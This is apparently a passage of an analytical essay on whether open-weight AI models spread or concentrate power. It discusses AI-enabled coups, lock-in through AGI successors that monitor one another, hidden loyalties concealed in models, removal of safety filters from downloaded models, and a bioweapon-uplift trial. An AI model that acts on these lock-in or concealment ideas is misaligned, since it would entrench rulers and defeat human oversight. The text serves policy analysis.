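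*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument in which powerful humans stay in charge. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments to neglect their citizens when most of their revenue comes from oil or minerals. As the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarizes the argument, AI becomes the dominant factor of production, which reduces the incentive to invest in people. A company or state would then rely on AI for revenue, as some governments rely on oil, and could also use it to do office work.

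Oil states provide evidence for this argument, but it is mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, helped by strong institutions it had already built. Oil has also never made a ruler entirely independent of his people. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 helped bring down the Shah. If AI had run the oilfields, the workers would not have had that leverage, so comparisons with oil states may underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

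*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs can still vote and those who keep them can strike. If unemployment rises sharply while governments still depend on both groups, voters may force those governments to tax AI, slow its use or give the public a share in owning it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each country and company fears falling behind its competitors, and that AI could also make it harder for citizens to organise. These are reasons a public response might fail, but they do not show that failure is inevitable.

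### Why such rule might last

A tyranny that begins with AI could still end as earlier ones did. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes ended. These governments tried to remake human nature by terror and to control every part of life. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. Caplan saw no serious opposition to Hitler at home, and thought Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad.

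Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then changed course. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, though it remained a dictatorship. Mikhail Gorbachev's modest reforms grew until the Soviet Union fell apart. Caplan argues that new leaders made these changes because they were unwilling to keep accepting the harm these systems did, not because the systems did not work. His evidence is that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

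They had lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by closing its borders, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes too weak to resist them. Caplan concluded that totalitarianism would be much more stable if it covered the whole world, or if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he said he most feared two things: any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and political movement towards a world government.

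Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could solve the problem of succession, because a ruler could give his goals to artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and leave them in charge after his death. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

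Computer engineers know how to keep information from degrading over long periods. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If the institution always goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. Adding more copies reduces the chance exponentially. The same method also protects calculations, and it lengthens a calculation of *w* steps to only roughly *w* log *w* steps.

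An AI may stop pursuing a goal even if the goal is perfectly preserved, because the AI has to learn about a changing world and its values may change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI before any important decision, have AIs monitor one another, or forbid lines of thought that might lead to doubt. They are less sure of this argument than of the one about storage. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

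A ruler could achieve all this in stages, making his regime secure for a few decades, using that time to make it secure for a few centuries, and so on. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

That conclusion holds only if the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. AI might help one country's dictator deal with dissent and succession, but he would still face foreign rivals. Succession may also matter less than Caplan believed, since most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

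Amodei fears two dangers from authoritarian states, repression at home and permanent military superiority. Repression at home would still leave rival states as a source of pressure and better ideas. But a state with permanent military superiority could conquer its rivals or prevent them from ever building comparable AI, which would bring it much closer to meeting the condition that Finnveden and colleagues set.

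### Rivals, armies and the lack of a precedent

Several companies and governments are competing to build the best AI, and none wants another to dominate. This makes it harder for any one of them to take over the world. Competition does less to prevent a coup within one country, because a president who controls an automated army only has to overpower his own parliament and courts, not foreign armies. It also contributes to the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it pushes each side to replace people with AI sooner.

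Existing institutions also start with most of the weapons. An AI company depends on data centres the police can enter and power lines the government can cut. To seize power, its chief executive would have to win over the armed forces, secretly control the AI inside them or build weapons of his own. Each takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. The objection is much weaker when the plotter is the head of state, who already commands the army and can claim the law is on his side. A legislature can still decide how far to automate the armed forces and whose orders the machines must follow, but it has to do so while there are still human soldiers to back it up.

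Nobody has yet seized power in the way that Davidson and his co-authors describe. This is only weak evidence that nobody ever will, because no one has had AI that could replace an army. But it also means that their argument relies on reasoning about incentives and comparisons with past coups, and can't be checked against an actual case. The argument that such power could be permanent is even harder to test. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed this among the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

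Estimates of the probability are also poorly supported. Caplan, quoted by Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He stressed how much guesswork this involved, and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his figure comes to about half a percent per century. But if AI is what makes such a regime possible, much of the risk could fall in the decades after the technology arrives.

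Finnveden and colleagues give at least a 20% probability that a society *could* be made stable for a trillion years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to do it. Multiplying their figure by Caplan's would not give the risk from AI, because the two are estimates of different things and neither is based on observed frequencies. The estimates are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but we can't tell from them whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand, or how much public access to AI would change it.

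### What public access would change

Public access to AI would do little to counter an army of machines that obeys one person, or the secretly trained military model that Amodei fears. A citizen with the same AI model as the army would not have the army's drones and could not change whose orders they follow.

Gradual disempowerment does not depend on secrecy either. People lose their bargaining power because AI does their work more cheaply, which happens even if everyone can download the AI. Open access may speed this up, since every employer can then use the AI. Drago and Laine nevertheless want AI to spread widely, so that ordinary people can use it to remain economically important. That could work as long as a person with AI produces something that AI alone cannot. After that, owning a copy brings in little money, because nobody pays much for what everyone already has. The income goes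 to those who own scarce things such as chips, energy and land.

Open access might partly help with hidden loyalties. If a company publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can look for signs that it secretly serves someone. But they need to examine the version that the army or government uses, with methods that can find a loyalty its makers have tried to conceal. Official inspectors could do the same work without a public release. Publication also carries a risk, because a developer could hide a loyalty in a popular open-weight model and let other people install it.

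If a small group's advantage comes from a model that nobody else can use, giving everyone that model removes that advantage. This is the strongest part of Howard's argument that licensing would create a dominant elite. But the release would have to include the best current model, since one that the group has already surpassed would give the public little protection. The group would also keep any advantage it has in computing power.

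Access also affects the balance between countries. A capable open-weight model could help smaller states keep up with the leading powers, provided they have enough chips, and so preserve the outside world that Caplan thought was important in ending totalitarian rule. But it could also help those states' governments watch and control their own people. Open release might therefore make a global dictatorship less likely but national ones more secure. Someone concerned only with existential catastrophe in the strict sense might consider that an improvement, but the people living under those national dictatorships would be worse off.

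## Does releasing a model's weights give people power?

Releasing a model's weights increases the absolute power of anyone who can run the model, meaning they can do more, such as translate a contract or find a flaw in a program. It doesn't necessarily increase their relative power, which is what they can do compared with those who might oppose them. The argument from concentrated power is about relative power, because a group can dominate even capable people by being far ahead of them.

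Suppose a university group with 8 chips and a company with 1,000,000 chips hold the same released weights. The release gave the group a model of a quality it did not have before. But if one copy of the model occupies 8 chips, the company can run 125,000 copies while the group runs one. The company still has 125,000 times the group's computing power, as it did before the release.

That ratio exaggerates the company's advantage wherever extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If results grow only with the square root of the number of chips, the company achieves about 354 times as much as the group. If they grow with the fourth root, it achieves about 19 times as much. For some purposes the ratio hardly matters. For example, a journalist searching leaked accounts only needs a model that is good enough, and the company's other copies do not make hers worse. The ratio matters most when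 two parties want something only one can have, such as being first to build the next AI.

Small owners could also combine, but it would take 125,000 such groups to match the company's chips. They would have to agree on an aim and divide the work, whereas the company's managers can give an order.

Even 8 chips may be too few. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Split across 8 chips, that is 195 gigabytes per chip, but Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A user would need 20 H100s just to hold the model. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Latent Space (2026). This reduces computation, but all the weights must still be in memory. Most people will therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it. Having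 several hosts to choose from is better than having only one, but users don't control any of them.

### What a lag is worth

How much power open weights give people depends on how far they lag behind closed models, as well as on hardware. Suppose that AI capability doubles every *d* months and that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *L* months. Whoever has the closed model is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If capability doubles every 4 months, a 4-month lag gives them a lead of a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the same lag gives them a factor of 16, and open developers would have to cut the lag to a month to keep the factor at 2.

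| Capability doubles every | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 | 256 |

These factors are illustrations, because nobody can measure capability on a scale where "twice as capable" has an exact meaning. But they show that the balance of power can shift even if the lag stays the same. If AI starts speeding up AI research, open developers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap was shorter than before but "the months are denser now".

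The longer lags in the table matter because developers can use a model before they publish it. If a company works with a new model for two months before anyone else sees it, and open models trail its published models by four months, the company is six months ahead.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (29 May 2026) that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points.

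A change of one month means little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 152, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scores 159, with an overlapping interval of 156 to 167.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved in the meantime. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index from the company Artificial Analysis to calculate how much earlier a closed model had reached each new open model's score. In June 2026 Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 60.

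The size of the lag depends on the test too. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, although open models may score lower on private tests because the outside companies hosting them run them badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

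Kimi K3 appeared after Epoch's May estimate, and experts disagreed about how much of the gap it had closed. Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, put the gap at three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and probably six, because he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. He also cited Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that the underlying model, before its final training, was about eight months behind. With capability doubling every four months, a gap of three to eight months is a 1.7-fold to 4-fold difference in capability.

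All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep for themselves. Epoch's table lists one, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no score. The omission matters a great deal for the argument about concentrated power, because a group planning to dominate others would have good reason not to release its best model.

### Who uses open models and who earns from them

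Mozilla's first *State of Open Source AI* report, published in July 2026, estimated that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report as putting open models' share at 20% of tokens. Closed models earn about 12 times as much per unit of use if a third is right, and about 6 times as much if 20% is right.

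That difference is partly good news because it saves users money. But developers use revenue to pay for chips, staff and the next model. A developer with a large share of use and a tiny share of revenue needs someone else to finance its training runs.

Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, explains that Mozilla's estimate of use relies on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one interface. Its figures exclude people who use the ChatGPT app and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the popularity of open models. They also exclude everyone who runs a model on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows how large this private use is because it leaves no record with a provider, which is part of its appeal.

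Open models' share of use on OpenRouter has grown quickly. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) reports OpenRouter's finding that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, and averaged 13% for the year. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an unofficial count of the ten largest developers on the service, shows closed models ahead by 60 to 40 in March 2026 and open models ahead by the same margin in mid-June.

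Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, however. Business Standard (2026) reports that by June the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter all had open weights, but open models did not lead in the number of requests. A model that writes three times as much text to complete the same task adds three times as many tokens to the count. Several early users, including OpenAI's Dean Ball, found K3 especially long-winded. The investor Tunguz says open models are still only a fraction of all AI use.

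The market for hosted models looks much more concentrated among US enterprises, where three providers have the 88% share mentioned earlier. That figure leaves out consumers, other countries and models that companies run themselves, and it comes from an employee of a competitor of the three. OpenRouter attracts programmers who want to switch between models, so they naturally choose differently from large American firms.

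### What stays concentrated

Even if open models became the most widely used, power might not spread with them. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They examined what goes into an AI system, including data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power as well as the model. They accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on a model. But few organisations can afford to collect and label the data, train a large model or offer it to millions of customers, and publishing the weights does not change that.

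Providers of hosted services also learn from their users. They can see which requests fail and use the answers people prefer to train the next model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that this information stays scattered when thousands of organisations run an open model separately. Open users therefore gain privacy but go without the pooled information that helps hosted services improve.

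Widder and colleagues also argued that openness can make large companies stronger. A company that publishes a model or a programming framework can benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements and from a supply of engineers who already know its tools. It may also want to lower the price of products that customers use together with its own, which economists call complements. When models are free, people have more money to spend on the chips and cloud services they need to run them.

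In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz applied this explanation to the Open Weights letter. He observed that its signatories wanted other companies' products to become cheap and open, and quoted a reader who sarcastically looked forward to the open-source release of Windows and Nvidia's software. Closed developers also have commercial reasons to want restrictions.

This criticism shows that open weights are not enough to make power equal. It is less convincing as an argument that they make inequality worse. If a developer keeps its model closed, data, computing power and customers are just as concentrated, and so is control of the model. Openness increases concentration only if it strengthens the companies that own the other resources more than it weakens those that own the models, or if politicians treat it as a substitute for competition law. Either could happen, but the fact that large companies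 profit from open weights doesn't show that either will.

### A few developers, most of them Chinese

People who use open models also depend on someone else to train the next one. In July 2026 Lambert ranked the eight developers with the strongest models. Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were the only models he listed that had open weights or would soon have them. A third developer on the list, Alibaba, had just promised to release its largest open model yet. All three companies are Chinese. The American company Thinking Machines had recently released Inkling, but Lambert did not think it was in the same class as K3.

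Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from its site over the previous year, more than those of any other country. Models published by independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. That increase is evidence that many people now take part in open AI, but an independent developer can publish an adapted or compressed copy of a large company's model without training one from scratch.

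Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter in spring 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the unofficial count, in which all open models together had only 40% in March. No single Chinese company has kept the lead. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek lost it to MiniMax and Moonshot, and Alibaba, Tencent and others later gained shares. Users who dislike one developer can switch to another, but a decision by the Chinese government could affect all of these developers.

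Companies could also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Lambert thinks most Chinese companies would rather build the best AI than give it away, and that they published their models because they needed attention, customers and feedback. Ball thinks they publish partly because a Chinese model that is not quite the best is hard to sell. If either is right, a company might stop publishing once it catches up. Meta, long the best-known supporter of open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes.

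The Chinese government encourages openness. Xi Jinping endorsed it in a speech at the World AI Conference in the same week that Moonshot unveiled K3. But The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry might still tighten export controls. Mowshowitz expects the government to restrict open releases firmly if it decides they have become dangerous. Brookings warns that American rules penalising open weights would leave leadership in open models to other countries, which would deepen the dependence.

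Downloaded copies would keep working if new releases stopped, but they would soon fall further behind. Suppose again that capability doubles every four months and that open models lag by four months. After a year without new open models, the lag would be 16 months, and the most capable models would have gone from 2 times as capable as the open ones to 16 times.

### Could open weights centralise power?

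Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI strategy before he joined OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open weights might concentrate power in the state. Most of his critics responded to one phrase, "full AI communism". The post itself, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, makes an economic argument, and it depends on a claim that Ball had set out in a June essay quoted by Willison. Put together, the steps are:

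1. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and a developer has only a few months to earn the money back before rivals catch up.
2. A comparable model that anyone can download reduces what the developer can charge.
3. Investors therefore put less money into chips and data centres, and the frontier advances more slowly. Open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist".
4. If open models come to dominate, private companies may be unable to pay for the next generation, so the state will provide AI as "digital public infrastructure".

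Ball called this last outcome probable and "a dystopian hellscape". He later explained that he meant the speed at which the best models improve. According to Chizhik, Ball thought open models spread through the economy about as quickly as closed ones. He has praised open-source AI since at least 2024 and opposed a ban on Chinese open models, so he was not calling for prohibition.

OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak answered that open weights decentralise power. He also said that OpenAI does not tell its employees what to write and has no agreed view on many of these subjects. Critics suspected Ball of defending his employer's profits, but Mowshowitz, who had followed Ball's work for years, found the post entirely consistent with his views before he joined the company.

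Lambert agreed with Ball that open weights slow investment at the frontier. He welcomed this, because it gives society more time to adapt and reduces the power of the leading companies. The formula for the lag supports his view in one respect, since a slower frontier would be easier for everyone else to keep up with. If open releases slowed the doubling of capability from every four months to every six, the capability gap from a four-month lag would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.6.

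There is little evidence yet on whether investment will fall. Google's shares fell 4.4% and Nvidia's more than 2% on one day after K3 appeared, but by the end of July Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre that could cost over $500 billion. Open releases can also speed up progress at the frontier by letting other developers build on them, and Mowshowitz believes they did so in the past.

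The step to state control drew the most objections. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) pointed out that private companies often pay for things everyone can use for free. Linux is free, but it became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud industry because companies earned money from other products. He also accused Ball of inconsistency, arguing that if the frontier remains valuable, customers will pay for it and free models will not stop investment.

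That accusation is hasty, because a model can be very valuable to its users even if its developer cannot recover the cost before somebody offers a free substitute. Governments grant patents to address a similar problem. How serious the problem is here depends on how much the developer invests and how long its lead lasts, and Stout does not estimate either.

Ball responded to the comparison with Linux by saying that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, answered in *America Should Out-Open China* that the internet also needed vast investment in cables and data centres, although its basic protocols were open. Profits moved to infrastructure, applications and services. The group argued that if selling tokens cannot pay for the next training run, another business might pay for it. Mowshowitz doubted that this would work at the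 current level of spending.

Stout and Coin Center may be right that private money would still pay for frontier models, but much of it would then come from companies that own infrastructure, applications and access to customers. These are among the resources that Widder and colleagues found to be concentrated. So the stronger this reply to Ball is, the less it supports the hope that open weights will spread power widely.

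Ball's prediction has some support from people who want more openness. He recalls that when he worked in government, many "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance quickly, lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open AI will not become a true public good without public institutions. But a state that pays for a model does not necessarily control how people use it, because the government cannot withdraw the weights once a publicly funded laboratory has published them. The government would still control which model the laboratory trains next, but this would amount to the domination Ball fears only if no private company or foreign state could build a comparable model.

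Ball and Barak could therefore both be right. Open weights decentralise the use of existing models but make it harder for independent companies to pay for new ones. The second effect may matter more for lasting dominance, because old models lose value quickly when new models improve fast.

### What access secures

A person who can run a capable model gains several benefits, including privacy, even without matching a large company. Coin Center notes that when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, the attackers' code and the compromised passwords never left Hugging Face's own machines. The dissidents whom Gladstein trains need the same protection.

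Open weights can also keep a model available when its developer can't meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run short of computing power. Once the weights were public, other companies could offer the model to the customers Moonshot had turned away. If the model had stayed closed, those customers would have had to wait for Moonshot.

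Access also lets researchers choose their own questions. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. With the weights, scientists can study what happens inside a model and repeat one another's experiments on a version that does not change, but they cannot trace its behaviour back to training data they have never seen. For reasons like this, James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that science needs fully open-source models.

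Open weights most clearly increase the power of buyers relative to sellers. They let buyers switch to an open model, which Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls a "credible right to exit". Suppose a closed model's help with a task is worth $100 to a hospital. An open model's help is worth $95 and costs $10 to run, which leaves the hospital $85 better off. The closed provider can then charge at most $15, whereas a monopolist could charge nearly $100. The hospital benefits even if it never uses the open model, as long as it could easily switch.

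Mozilla calculated that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from roughly $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years, and it attributed much of the drop to open models. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered prices anyway, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from competition from open models.

The leverage also weakens as open models fall behind. If the open model's help were worth only $40, the hospital would gain $30 from it, and the closed provider could charge up to $70. The leverage works only on a provider that needs customers. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens isn't selling them anything, so they can't threaten to take their business elsewhere.

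## Could an open release lead to a catastrophe?

Releasing a model's weights adds more to people's absolute power than to their power relative to others, but absolute power is enough for some crimes. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a pathogen and a way to spread it, not data centres to match Google's, and others' greater resources may not stop him. The case against open release is mostly about harms like this, which a single successful attempt can cause.

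### The vulnerable world

Bostrom set out the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided one mostly through luck, since scientists often cannot tell what a discovery will make possible until they have made it.

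Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have released nuclear energy with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have banned such common materials, and sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city.

Bostrom expected a black ball to cause devastation if states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing dangerous things in secret, countries cannot reliably cooperate against global dangers, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. All three conditions hold today. He did not claim that the urn contains a black ball, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

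An AI model could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone build a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons are hard to build because the materials are scarce, but biological weapons are hard to build partly because few people have the skill, which a model might supply. The operator of a hosted service can refuse or report a suspicious customer, but nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded copy.

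Bostrom considered four remedies: holding back dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, far more effective policing and stronger global government. He expected only limited help from the first two. He illustrated such policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects preparations for an attack.

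Critics object that a tyrant would want exactly this apparatus. Combined with a global government, it would also remove the foreign rivals and secret opposition that have helped end past dictatorships. Bostrom acknowledged this risk and called it "turnkey totalitarianism". The objection is especially serious if "existential" is used in its strict sense. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either of these, but not from a permanent tyranny.

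The objection is a reason to reject the remedy, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is wrong. It also gives people who fear surveillance a reason to be careful about release. A government has to watch only three laboratories if they alone have a capability that could devastate the world, but it has a reason to watch everyone if everyone has it. Keeping such a capability from spreading might also require intrusive controls, though, since officials would have to know who was training large models in every country. Which policy leads to more surveillance depends on how many people could build the capability on their own.

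### One success among many attempts

Suppose that *n* people attempt an attack and each independently succeeds with probability *p* (not the *p* in the earlier formula for the value of release). All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Each attacker's chance of success | 100 attackers | 1,000 attackers | 10,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
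| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each of 1,000 attackers has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If each has a one in a hundred thousand chance, it is 1%. Both chances look negligible for any single person, and nobody can measure either directly. When the total risk is small, it roughly equals the number of attackers times each one's chance of success, so multiplying either number by ten makes a catastrophe about ten times as likely.

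The formula, like any argument that simply multiplies a small chance by a large population, can exaggerate the danger because attackers often fail for the same reason. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of working at all, and if it works, each attacker has a 10% chance of carrying it out. The average attacker still has a 0.1% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers succeeds is only about 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if their chances were independent, because 99% of the time the method doesn't work and they all fail.

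Open release could increase *n*, because people a hosted service would have turned away could try, but it would not make many more people want to commit mass murder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and altering the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Some of the contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes such models. Their argument is sound for now, but attackers can rent hardware, and a later, smaller model may do what only a large one can do today.

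Release could increase *p* by giving attackers knowledge, advice and labour without safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can switch off filters that run alongside a downloaded model and can retrain the model itself. Known defences against retraining only make it take more work.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues write that this seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the data. It is unclear whether it could work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

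Other defences lie outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and screen requests for dangerous sequences, which lowers an attacker's chance of success whatever software he uses. Early detection and vaccine stockpiles limit the damage if an attack succeeds. Bengio and colleagues listed many such measures but found little evidence of how well they work against threats from AI.

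### Measuring what a release adds

An attacker who could have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook is no evidence against open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed to judge a release by its marginal risk, or the harm that it adds. Their method has six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
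2. Estimate how serious the threat already is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse than existing technology and closed models do.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk to be low at the time for the automatic detection of software flaws, but considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because open image generators made such images much easier to produce and there were few effective defences. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm is grave and well documented, and it happened without a model near the frontier.

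Bengio and colleagues object that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when the marginal risk of each release seems acceptable. Suppose that each new open model raises attackers' chance of success by 20% over the model before it. After ten releases, their chance is about six times what it was. If 1,000 attackers each started with a one in 100,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds rises from 1% to 6%.

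The choice of baseline also affects developers' incentives. Once one company has published a dangerous model, another can publish an equally dangerous one and correctly say that it adds almost no risk. This is a reasonable defence for the second company, since withholding a near-copy protects nobody, though it is a poor excuse for the first. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure of what one release changes, but governments also need to estimate total risk to learn how much danger the world is in.

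### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

The best evidence on *p* in biology comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a human teacher on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

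Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

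The main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely as with the internet alone. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

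If an attacker's overall chance of success rose by the same factor of 1.4, the effect would depend on the initial chance. If 1,000 attackers each had a one in 100,000 chance, the risk of at least one success would rise from 1% to 1.4%. If each had a one in 1,000 chance, it would rise from 63% to 75%. The factor could also compound over a long project. If each of five independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since its estimate for all three core tasks together was only 1.3, but this estimate is uncertain too.

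The trial overstated what a novice could do, in that the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into a single project. But it may also have understated the danger, because many participants used the models clumsily, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Experts may also gain more than novices, because they can tell good advice from bad.

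The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, which was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Most importantly, the study used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A reassuring result from 2025 therefore cannot settle the question for later models, although failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one.

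### A developer attacks its own model

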